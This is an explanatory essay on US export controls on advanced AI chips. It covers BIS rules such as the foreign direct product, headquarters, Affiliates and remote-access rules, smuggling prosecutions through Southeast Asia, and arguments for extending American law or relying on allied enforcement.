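# Export controls on AI chips beyond national borders: foreign-based firms, overseas Chinese business networks and enforcement through other governments

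## Whom an export control binds, and where gaps arise

An export control forbids the sale of certain goods, software or technology to certain foreign buyers without a government licence. The American rules for civilian and "dual-use" products (those with both commercial and military uses) are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Since October 2022 the EAR have restricted the supply to China of the most powerful chips for training and running AI models. BIS gives China's military modernisation and surveillance programmes as its reasons in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

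Much of the trade in these chips runs through other countries. Typically, a Californian company designs the chip, a factory in Taiwan makes it, and other Asian firms build it into a server, which a distributor may then sell to a data centre in yet another country. Many of the firms that buy, resell or rent out this hardware are foreign-based, meaning established outside both the United States and mainland China. Chinese nationals or people of Chinese descent run some of them.

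People who want the controls to work disagree about what to do with these firms. Some would extend American law to more of them. Others would rely on the governments of the countries where the firms operate, or would put the burden on chip sellers and use tracking features in the chips. Some critics think American rules already reach too far. Choosing between these views requires knowing whom the existing rules bind, which includes more people and companies than the word "export" suggests.

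### Persons, items, destinations and users

The narrowest kind of control binds a country's own people and companies. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a university guide to the US rules, defines a "US person" as a US citizen, green-card holder, refugee or person with asylum, or an entity incorporated under US law. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) told US persons that they need a licence to support the development or production of certain advanced chips in China. Such controls can apply even when the work involves no American product, so an American engineer who services a Japanese machine in an advanced Chinese chip plant may need a US licence. One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) that no American ally had placed a similar restriction on its own citizens, which would mean that the engineer's Japanese colleague had no such duty under Japanese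 law.

An export control that binds only US persons stops covering goods at the first resale by a foreign buyer. Suppose an American company sells a server to a reseller in Singapore, honestly believing that the server will stay there. The company has complied, and because the reseller is not a US person, the rule does not cover anything the reseller does next, including selling the server to a buyer in Shanghai the following week.

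The EAR avoid this by controlling the goods themselves. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, items of US origin are subject to the regulations "wherever located". Foreign-made products are also covered if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of their value, 25% for most destinations. The foreign direct product rule extends the regulations to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment.

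The EAR cover both re-exports and in-country transfers of goods that are already overseas. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Reexport* defines a re-export as a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a handover from one person to another within one foreign country. The bureau's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items* (2015) warns foreign companies that a US-origin item stays under the regulations "regardless of how many times it is reexported, transferred, or sold". A Singaporean company with no American owner, employee or office therefore breaks US law if it sends a controlled chip to China without a required licence.

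BIS applies this to foreign firms. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* reports that a European company agreed to a $1.5 million settlement with BIS in January 2026 over chip-making items that its Chinese subsidiary had transferred within China to a chip plant on the Entity List. This is the BIS list of foreign parties that may not receive controlled items without a licence.

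Whether the sale of an item subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it will end up, who will use it and for what. Controls on destinations apply to groups of countries. The most important group here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Controls on end users apply either to named firms, such as those on the Entity List, or to any firm that fits a description.

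### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its first controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted the supply to China of advanced chips, computers that contain them, and certain other items for use in supercomputers there. It also widened the range of foreign-made products that 28 listed entities in China could not obtain without a licence. Macau came under the same controls in January 2023. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) recounts that over that year BIS observed Chinese entities using third countries to divert or get access to restricted items. In response, BIS extended the licence requirement in October 2023 to more destinations, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab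 Emirates, though with a presumption that it would approve most applications. It also introduced the headquarters rule. Since 17 November 2023 a seller has needed a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world to a firm that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered, in China, Macau or another D:5 country.

US chip controls have applied to foreign re-exporters as well as Americans from the start. Before November 2026, however, they generally restricted sales to China and Macau and to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). A firm in Singapore or Malaysia without a Chinese parent could generally buy advanced chips without a licence, so long as the seller did not know of a forbidden onward buyer or use.

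The Biden administration tried to change this in January 2025 by issuing a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, but BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sales of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil have needed a licence since 19 November 2026, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States.

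### Making a rule and enforcing it

A state's power to make rules about conduct abroad is much wider than its power to act there. International law recognises several grounds for such rules, including the "protective principle", under which a state may regulate foreign conduct that threatens its key security interests. Teter, in *Out of Control* (2026), a critical study of the foreign direct product rule, accepts that controls on products with credible security implications plausibly fit this principle, but objects to versions of the rule that cover almost anything sold to a listed company, including laptops and cars. Controls on a short list of advanced chips are much easier to defend under this principle.

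Enforcement stops at the border unless the other state agrees. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule of international law permits it. Inside the United States, BIS can serve administrative subpoenas and inspect cargo, and investigators can ask to interview staff or copy data from company computers. In Singapore or Malaysia, American officials cannot compel any of this on their own authority. They can ask the host government to search premises or to arrest and extradite a suspect, but it may decline. They can also ask to carry out an end-use check, an official visit to verify that an item is at the declared location and that the buyer is using it as declared.

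BIS can still punish a foreign firm from a distance, by imposing civil penalties or barring it from receiving American exports. This is a serious threat to a company whose business depends on American chips, but it does little to deter a shell company that its owners can abandon and replace.

The November 2026 rule did not change this division of powers. Liu Han-Wei, who teaches law at Singapore Management University, said in *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia*, an explainer from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, that the rule places obligations on companies and does not formally delegate enforcement to Southeast Asian governments. Liu added that it still raises Washington's expectations of those governments, because it ties licensing decisions to how well each country's own export controls work.

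### One server, from California to Johor

Take a single server with eight advanced AI chips in it, and suppose that every firm that handles it is independent of the others.

The chip's designer is in California. American law binds it as a US person and also covers the chip technology it sends abroad. American investigators can reach its offices, records and managers. The gap between what the law covers and what officials can enforce is smaller here than anywhere else along the chip's route.

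The designer sends its files to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, in Taiwan. Taiwanese law governs the plant, but US law also applies to the chips under the foreign direct product rule, because the foundry makes them with American software and equipment. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that foundries and chip packagers themselves need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips if the designer lacks "approved" or "authorized" status under the BIS rules. American agents cannot search the plant under a US warrant, but a foundry that needs American machinery and customers has good reason to comply.

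A server maker, also in Taiwan, installs the chips in a server and sells it to a reseller in Singapore. The server is itself a controlled item because it contains these chips. The sale must satisfy both Taiwan's export law and the EAR, since complying with the American rules does not exempt a company from foreign ones. In 2024 the sale would have needed no American licence if the reseller had no Chinese parent company and the server maker did not know of a prohibited buyer for whom the reseller was acting. Today it needs one unless the reseller belongs to an American group.

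The reseller then sells the server to a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore. Singapore treats the sale as an ordinary export under its own customs and trade law, while BIS treats it as a re-export. The EAR apply even though the buyer and seller are both foreign and the server may never have been in the United States. A rule that bound only US persons would have stopped applying three firms earlier, because the designer was the last American company in the chain.

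Malaysian law governs the building in Johor and everyone in it. If the operator sells the server to another firm in Malaysia, the EAR cover the sale as an in-country transfer. But if the operator keeps the server and rents out its computing power, no hardware moves, and until November 2026 the American rules generally did not control such rentals.

The last party is the possible user, an AI developer in China. If someone in Malaysia ships the server to the developer without a licence, the shipper breaks US law, and so may others who knowingly took part. The developer is under Chinese law, and American investigators have no power in China. The developer could instead log in from China while the server stays in Johor. Since 19 November 2026 the remote-access rule has required a licence when a data centre supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an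 ultimate parent in China. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this duty can fall on a data-centre operator that had no part in importing the hardware.

### Three different gaps

Reports of Chinese firms "getting around" the controls often mix up three situations that call for different remedies.

One kind of gap arises where the conduct is lawful, and the main example is renting out chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company. BIS had advised for years that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the US National Security Council, called the practice a grey area but "technically legal" in an interview that CNA quotes. Closing this kind of gap takes a new rule rather than more police work, because there is no offence to investigate.

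How much of that earlier business was lawful is now in dispute. When BIS issued the remote-access rule, it asserted that an existing provision required a licence for some of these deals, such as those where a Chinese company bought the chips or took more than half of a data centre's computing power. It suggested that companies in violation report themselves. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster call the agency's assertions about past deployments "significant but contestable". The legal gap may therefore have been somewhat narrower than the industry believed, though nobody seems to doubt that smaller rentals needed no licence.

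In other cases the conduct is clearly illegal, but some of the people involved are out of reach of American law enforcement. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a network that it accuses of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. Prosecutors allege that two defendants, who ran companies in Virginia and New York, each conspired with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and of an AI company in mainland China. American agents can make arrests in Virginia, but they can't question the logistics company's employees in Hong Kong or seize its records there without the consent of authorities who have little reason to give it. A wider American rule would not help here, because the alleged exports were already illegal.

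The third gap is that the seller cannot tell who the real buyer is. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced an indictment accusing four people of buying controlled chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company with no legitimate role in the chip industry. They allegedly used fake contracts that named end users in Malaysia and Thailand, while the chips went to China. A supplier who believed the contracts would have seen an American customer with clients in two countries where no licence was necessary. All four defendants lived in the United States, which shows that hidden buyers are a problem even where American law fully applies and American police can enforce it.

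A single shipment can pass through more than one of these gaps. In August 2025 prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals who ran ALX Solutions, a California company, with sending chips to China from October 2022 until July 2025 through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, where American officials can only visit. According to Morrison Foerster, the complaint describes export papers that hid the buyer by listing forwarders as the final users, and payments from firms in China and Hong Kong that were not listed as receiving any goods. The company also failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore.

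Prosecutors still have to prove most of this, although one defendant in the Gatekeeper case has pleaded guilty. The cases are also a skewed sample, because prosecutors bring charges where they can find evidence and defendants, which is easier when a scheme involves a company or person on American soil. Schemes run wholly from abroad are less likely to reach an American court, and lawful rentals are not prosecuted at all.

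### Four groups of "Chinese" businesses

Discussions of Chinese buyers outside China tend not to distinguish between four groups that American law treats quite differently. The table shows what each group needed to buy advanced chips for use in Singapore or Malaysia, assuming that the firm is not on the Entity List and is not buying for a restricted user.

| Group | Licence needed just before 19 November 2026? | Licence needed since? |
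|---|---|---|
| Overseas subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes, since November 2023 | Yes |
| Firm founded and based abroad by Chinese nationals, with no Chinese parent company | Generally no | Yes |
| Long-settled ethnic Chinese business in Singapore or Malaysia | Generally no | Yes |
| US-headquartered firm that a Chinese American owns | Generally no | Generally no, if the supplier reports the sale to BIS |

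Under the headquarters rule, a Singapore subsidiary whose ultimate parent is in Beijing is a restricted buyer in Singapore, Malaysia and Germany. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, one purpose of the 2023 rules was to stop such companies from training AI models on servers set up in other countries.

A firm founded in Singapore by a Chinese national is harder to classify. The headquarters rule depends on where companies have their headquarters, not on the founder's nationality, and an individual shareholder is not a parent company. The rule therefore does not apply to a firm that really runs its business from Singapore and has no Chinese parent company, even if every director is a Chinese citizen. But an outsider may struggle to establish where the firm is really run, so evasion and ordinary emigration are easiest to confuse in these cases.

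Many ethnic Chinese businesses in Southeast Asia belong to families that have been citizens of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand for generations, and the chip controls contain no test of ethnicity. Nationality does matter in one part of the EAR, the rules on showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner, which treat the disclosure as an export or re-export to that person's country. Those rules use the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so a Malaysian of Chinese descent counts as Malaysian. Since November 2026, a Malaysian firm owned by an ethnic Chinese family has needed a licence to buy advanced chips because it is in Malaysia and has no American parent, and the same applies to its Malay-owned and Indian-owned competitors.

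Chinese Americans are US persons, and the EAR bind them as fully as any other American, including through the controls on what US persons do abroad. A Chinese American engineer who takes a job at an advanced chip plant in Shanghai may need a licence for the work itself, while that rule does not cover a Malaysian Chinese colleague. Chinese citizens with green cards are also US persons. Chinese nationals who live in the United States without a green card may not be, but they still cannot ship chips freely, because every item on American soil is subject to the EAR, whoever holds it.

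## The case for extending American law to products, owners and users

Almost nobody makes a leading AI chip without American design software or factory equipment at some stage, wherever the factory is and whoever owns it. Supporters of broader chip controls argue that American law should therefore apply throughout the supply chain, even after a product has been sold to a foreign buyer and resold.

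Much of the pressure to extend the law comes from Congress. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on China published an investigation, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*. According to the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), the committee reported that China buys large numbers of AI chips legally as well as running complex smuggling operations, and it backed several bills to tighten the controls. The legal purchases are especially important to the case for extending the law, because only a new rule can stop them. When BIS issued the remote-access rule that November, John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the committee, welcomed it for closing "dangerous export control loopholes China has been exploiting for years", as quoted in VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

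Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington national security research institute, adds a military argument in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026). He cites a *New York Times* report that the People's Liberation Army tried to buy advanced Nvidia chips both before and after the controls began, for units that work on nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and war games. The army kept buying them even as it used more processors from the Chinese company Huawei. Burnham concludes that China has no adequate domestic substitute. The case for closing foreign routes depends on that conclusion, because closing them would achieve much less if Chinese factories could supply the same computing power.

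Since 2020 American officials have extended the law to more foreign-made products, then to more owners, and most recently to people who only use the chips.

### Products: the foreign direct product rule

A chip with no American parts, made in a Taiwanese factory and shipped straight to China, can still be subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product rule. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, a lawyers' guide to the 2024 changes, calls even this basic idea "a pretty long reach for jurisdiction".

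The rule comes in several versions, but each combines the same three tests. The output test defines the kind of item. The input test is whether the manufacturer used American technology, software or equipment to make it. The last test concerns where the item is going or who will receive it. An item that meets all three is subject to the EAR. Whether a sale then needs a licence depends on other rules about destinations, users and uses.

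BIS wrote the Huawei version to close a gap left by the Entity List. Listing Huawei in May 2019 cut it off from most American goods, but not from the phone and network chips it designed itself and had made in Taiwan, which were not American goods. In May 2020 BIS extended the rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment. Huawei could still buy other companies' standard chips, so in August 2020 BIS widened the output test to cover almost any item made with the specified American technology, if a listed Huawei company was a party to the deal or the item was going into a Huawei product.

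By contrast, the advanced-computing version, which dates from October 2022, has a narrow output test, covering only chips above set performance levels and the computers that contain them, and a wide destination test. The destination test at first mainly concerned goods bound for China, but it now covers the whole world. According to an article in the National Law Review (2026), a chip that is subject to the EAR stays subject to it after a foreign company builds it into a foreign-made server. Nvidia's AI chips are made in Taiwan, so American authority over their resale from Singapore to Malaysia rests largely on this version.

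| Version | Output | American input | Destination or user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (August 2020) | Almost any item | Specified technology, software or factory equipment | Listed Huawei companies |
| Advanced computing (October 2022) | Powerful chips and computers containing them | Specified technology, software or factory equipment | Mainly China at first, now worldwide |
| Chip-making tools (December 2024) | A named set of advanced tools | Any US-origin chip inside the tool is enough | China, Macau and other D:5 countries |
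| Tools for listed plants (December 2024) | Nearly all other controlled tools | Any US-origin chip inside the tool is enough | Chip plants with a special mark on the Entity List |

The two newest versions of the foreign direct product rule come from BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS also told companies to presume that every chip-making tool contains an American chip. According to Mondaq, the input test therefore covers virtually every such tool in the world, so only the output and destination tests limit the rule's scope.

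BIS has used the rule against a large foreign manufacturer, the German company Bosch, which agreed in June 2026 to a penalty of about $36 million, half the value of the goods in question. Bosch had shipped foreign-made sensors and automotive software to Huawei and its listed affiliates without a licence over four years, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). The rule applies to such goods even if they never enter the United States. The Huawei version also extends beyond security-sensitive products, since these sensors go into phones, wearable devices and cars.

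### Owners: the headquarters rule and the argument over a lost year

In November 2023, the headquarters rule closed the route through overseas subsidiaries by making sellers check who owns the buyer. A sale to a Singapore firm needs a licence if a Beijing group owns the firm, even through a holding company in the Cayman Islands.

A move within the regulations later put the requirement on Chinese subsidiaries in doubt. BIS had originally placed it in a section on restricted end users. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 moved the part concerning the most powerful chips to a different section, where it became part of the worldwide licensing system. BIS gave up enforcing that system in May 2025 but left the text in place, so that summer this part of the requirement still sat in a rule that the government had publicly disowned.

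BIS did not address the question until 31 May 2026, when its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed, in response to questions from companies, that the 2023 requirement still applied. The agency explained that its non-enforcement policy did not cover sales for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. It added that, "until further notice", genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had.

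Burnham wrote for FDD that the government might have let American firms sell an unknown number of high-end chips to Chinese companies for over a year. He thought the permission to keep running existing chips suggested that such sales had taken place, and he noted that orders from Southeast Asia had surged over the same period. He wanted Congress to investigate and the Commerce Department to start taking away access to chips that Chinese firms had bought unlawfully.

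Trade lawyers mostly described the guidance as a clarification. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says it resolved an ambiguity about a requirement that had stayed in full force. National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) notes that the 2025 announcement did not repeal the AI Diffusion Rule or change older duties. It also acknowledges "industry-wide confusion" that could have led companies to break the law by accident.

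BIS has the stronger legal argument. Burnham presents the duty to get a licence as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, but the duty is 14 months older, and a policy of ignoring the new parts of a regulation does not cancel the old ones. FDD has the stronger case on enforcement. BIS left a basic question about its most important chip control publicly unanswered for a year, and the sentence about existing data centres would have been odd to include if nobody had bought chips in the meantime. But Burnham concedes that the number of chips involved is unclear, and orders from Southeast Asia would also have risen if American cloud companies were building there.

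### Owners: the Affiliates Rule

The headquarters rule applies to advanced computing items. The Entity List can cut a company off from a much wider range of goods, but until 2025 a listing did not cover the company's separately incorporated subsidiaries, even wholly owned ones. BIS applied each listing only to the named company and to any part of it in the same country that was not "legally distinct", such as a branch office under another name.

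A listed company could therefore set up a new firm abroad and buy through it until BIS found that firm and listed it too. In *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), BIS complained that it had to issue rule after rule to add such affiliates by name, while their owners remained free to create more. The Affiliates Rule instead automatically extended the same restrictions to any foreign firm in which one or more listed companies together owned at least 50%. BIS borrowed the threshold from the US Treasury, which has long used it for financial sanctions.

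A hypothetical electronics firm in Penang, Malaysia, could be 50% owned by its founder, 30% by one listed Chinese company and 20% by another. The rule would cover the firm because the two Chinese stakes add up to 50%, even if the two companies have nothing to do with each other. If the smaller investor sold one percentage point to an unlisted buyer, the total would fall to 49% and the automatic restriction would end. BIS would still regard the holdings as a "red flag", a warning sign that obliges a seller to investigate further.

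Indirect holdings also count. Suppose instead that one listed company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 50% of the Penang firm. The listed company's effective share of the profits is only 30%, but the holding company is restricted because of its owner, so its whole 50% stake counts.

For AI chips, the Affiliates Rule could catch firms that the headquarters rule misses. In the 30-and-20 example, the Penang firm has no single parent company in China, so a seller could plausibly conclude that the headquarters rule did not apply. The Affiliates Rule also covers firms whose listed owners are outside China.

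The difficulty for the seller is finding out who owns the customer. Before the Affiliates Rule, a seller could check a customer's name against the government's screening list. Under the rule that list is no longer complete, and a seller that misses a listed shareholder can be liable even for an honest mistake. A seller unsure of the ownership must resolve the doubt, find an applicable exception or ask for a licence. BIS argued that companies already do much of this work to comply with Treasury sanctions, but conceded that ownership information is scarce in some places, especially where the listed owner is a private company.

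The rule took effect on 29 September 2025, and the government suspended it six weeks later, on 10 November, as part of a trade truce with China. The Federal Register notice (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026, but it now runs until 10 January 2027. In the meantime the "legally distinct" standard is back in force, so the Penang firm is unrestricted unless BIS lists it by name or another rule applies.

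BIS had written that protecting national security required the Affiliates Rule "or a stricter rule", but the administration then gave it up for more than a year in a trade negotiation. That makes it harder to argue that the extension is a security necessity. It also leaves companies guessing whether the rule will return when they decide whether to pay for ownership checks or restructure to get under 50%.

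### Users: the remote-access rule

Neither ownership rule covers a Chinese company that rents time on someone else's chips instead of buying its own. BIS advised in January 2009 and again in 2014 that such rentals fell outside its rules, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* quotes Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, telling colleagues that this gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls, since rules on physical shipments do not apply to access through the cloud. Lawler's Remote Access Security Act passed the House in January 2026 but has not become law.

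BIS acted by regulation, releasing the remote-access rule on 16 November 2026. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect three days later, when the government published it in the Federal Register, though some press reports said it took effect immediately.

The same document formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after BIS had stopped enforcing it. The repeal ended the system of country tiers and the controls on model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model). Two main controls replace them, one on what data centres do with their chips and one on shipments to particular countries. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries to which shipments of these chips now generally need a licence, up from about 40. The new country controls are therefore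 much narrower than those in the AI Diffusion Rule, but the test for data centres applies everywhere outside the United States.

A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The restricted companies are the same as under the headquarters rule. A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations, in trillions per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can carry out about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,832 (1,979 × 8). At that rate, it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold.

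That is 95 whole servers with eight H100s each. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the equivalents for newer hardware as 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips or five of its GB200 racks, which hold 72 chips each. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

The threshold applies to the computing power that restricted companies can use, not to the data centre's total size. An operator with 20,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese developer without reaching the threshold. If a second Chinese company rented another 100, the operator would probably exceed it, because the rule appears to add up the computing power available to all restricted customers.

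BIS also adds up capacity across sites that share work and data as a single system, even if their only connection is digital. Suppose an operator serves a Chinese developer with 500 H100s in Johor and 300 in Batam, Indonesia. If the two sites work as one pool, they count as 800 chips and need a licence. The rule does not on its face add together rentals from separate companies with unlinked data centres, so a developer could still rent a sizeable total from several of them.

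The EAR define an in-country transfer as a change in the "end use or end user" of an item within the same foreign country. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty On German Company* (2026) points out that the item need not move. BIS uses this definition to regulate chips that are already abroad. If an operator in Johor bought 1,000 H100s for Malaysian customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, BIS regards the switch as a transfer that needs a licence, which is how a law about goods comes to cover a rental. Lawyers at WilmerHale doubt that Congress has given BIS the authority for all of this, given that the agency itself had supported a bill to grant it.

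Chinese companies cannot avoid the rule by renting chips through a middleman. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that uses the chips to train an AI model for a Chinese company, or that supplies such a company with models. A Singaporean start-up with no Chinese owner could therefore create a licensing problem for the data centre it rents from by taking on a large Chinese client.

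"Knowledge" under the EAR includes being aware of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS expects suppliers to find out how a data centre checks its own customers, and to be able to hand that information over. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. Suppliers that ship without a licence must also warn the recipient that a later change of use may require one, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

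These checks are wider than the test for needing a licence, because they cover whether persons located in China directly or indirectly own or control any customer, not only whether the customer has a Chinese parent company. Holland & Knight read this as a sign that BIS may consider control as well as ownership when it identifies a company's ultimate parent. If so, a Singapore firm whose main shareholder lives in Shanghai would at least face questions, though the headquarters rule as usually understood would not restrict it.

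Data centres that were already supplying restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. A pending application is not enough. BIS has promised to decide case by case but has not explained what happens to operators still waiting for a decision on the last day. The stated consequence of continuing without a licence is "future export restrictions".

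The data-centre control has one exemption. It covers computing power used only to recommend products or content, as online shops and social media platforms do, and applies only if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify.

The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies whatever the buyer plans to do with the chips, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. US-headquartered recipients are exempt only if the supplier files monthly reports identifying the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

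That exemption does not cover the data-centre control. An American cloud company can bring H100s into Johor without a licence, but it will need one to rent 800 of them to a Chinese firm. A Malaysian competitor needs a licence to obtain the chips and must also satisfy the data-centre control. The rule does not apply to data centres inside the United States, according to the National Law Review article, because chips that stay in the country have not been exported. A Chinese company may therefore rent the same chips in Virginia without the licence required in Johor.

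This difference may have a practical reason, since American officials can inspect the building in Virginia and subpoena its records. But the difference does not fit well with the argument that Chinese companies should not have the computing power at all, and neither does the government's policy on direct sales. Since January 2026 BIS has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, to approved customers in China itself. Burnham listed such sales among the administration's conflicting policies.

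BIS's claim that some large rentals needed a licence all along rests on one word in the headquarters rule, which applies to chips "for" a restricted company. The National Law Review article objects that this reading makes the ban retroactive. BIS could have announced this reading in May 2026, when it issued guidance on the same requirement, but the guidance does not mention remote users.

### What the rules cannot do alone

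None of these extensions lets American officials see what happens inside another country. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip remains subject to American law after a resale in Johor, but the evidence of the resale is in Malaysian customs files, bank accounts and warehouses. Bosch reported itself, but a multinational with customers and a reputation in the United States has reasons to do so that a small reseller lacks.

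The ownership rules rely on information that foreign governments collect and can withhold. The Affiliates Rule, if it returns, will require accurate shareholding figures, because a difference of one percentage point can decide whether the rule applies. An exporter can ask the buyer for documents, but neither the exporter nor BIS can compel a foreign company registry or tax office to confirm them.

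Computing power is even harder to track, because an operator can change customers without shipping anything that customs could inspect. The evidence is in the operator's contracts, bills and access records. BIS can require suppliers to get information from an operator before selling it more chips, which gives an operator that wants more good reason to cooperate. BIS has much less leverage over an operator that already has all the chips it needs, unless the host government is willing to inspect the site and act on what it finds.

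The case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore with facilities in Malaysia, shows how American officials investigate a firm abroad. According to a government statement described in NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating possible violations in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. American officials carried out an end-use check in Singapore and interviewed Megaspeed's then chief executive, then opened a criminal investigation in 2025. By June of that year Nvidia had put the company on its "no sell" list. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate. The American criminal investigation was still open in November 2026.

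The remote-access rule puts some pressure on host governments. When BIS considers a licence for one of the five countries, it will weigh how effective that country's export controls are and how well its officials work with BIS. Greenberg Traurig reports that the agency will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and that it has named possible penalties, including restrictions on imports from their countries and further licence requirements for chips.

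## The case for enforcement by other governments

Only the government of the country where a reseller operates can search its premises, seize its records or make arrests there. Supporters of joint controls argue that American rules will work only if other governments adopt similar rules and use these powers to enforce them.

Kevin Wolf, who oversaw export licensing policy at BIS under President Obama, has argued for years that other governments should help enforce the controls. In *Kevin Wolf Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee*, Wolf (2023) urged the US government to set up joint data analysis and investigations with its allies, with particular attention to worldwide networks of distributors and resellers.

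Other governments often lack legal tools as well as staff. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that allied governments can usually add a product to their own control lists but have no real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. European Union countries also have no list of restricted buyers, and must use sanctions law to block a named company. Japan has such a list, but only for buyers linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. The Netherlands can therefore require a licence for a particular model of machine, but has no ready way to stop a Chinese chipmaker from buying other equipment.

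### When a rival can fill the order

Joint controls also address competition between suppliers. If American companies have to stop selling a product but a Japanese company can offer an equivalent, the Chinese buyer switches suppliers and the control achieves little. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, made this point at a House hearing described in Export Compliance Daily's *US should make better use of chip export control authorities* (2025). In *Choking on Export Controls?* (2025), Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recalls arguing in 2023 that cooperation with allies was vital to chip controls.

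Wolf adds that a control imposed by one country alone can do harm as well as fail. Foreign competitors earn the money that American companies lose and can spend it on research. Foreign customers who fear the next American rule also have a reason to remove American parts, even harmless ones, from their products. Removing them would gradually weaken the foreign direct product rule, which depends on American inputs.

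The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025) compared how much large makers of chip-making equipment sold to Chinese firms that were under US restrictions at the time. It found a wide gap between American and foreign companies, and concluded that US controls appeared to have put American firms at a disadvantage. Because the companies make different machines, the gap does not show how many orders moved from one supplier to another.

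### Why each supplier would rather let the other restrict

Suppose two countries make the same kind of chip-making tool, and Chinese orders are worth 6 units in total. If both countries sell, each earns 3. If both refuse, neither earns anything, but each gains security that it values at 4. If only one sells, it earns all 6 and neither gains security, because China still gets the tools.

| | B restricts | B sells |
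|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A sells** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Country A does better by selling, no matter what B does. It gets 6 instead of 4 if B restricts, and 3 instead of 0 if B sells. B faces the same choice, so both sell and get 3 each, though they would have got 4 each if both had restricted. Each country also gains whenever the other restricts, which gives it a reason to praise restraint by the other while it continues to sell.

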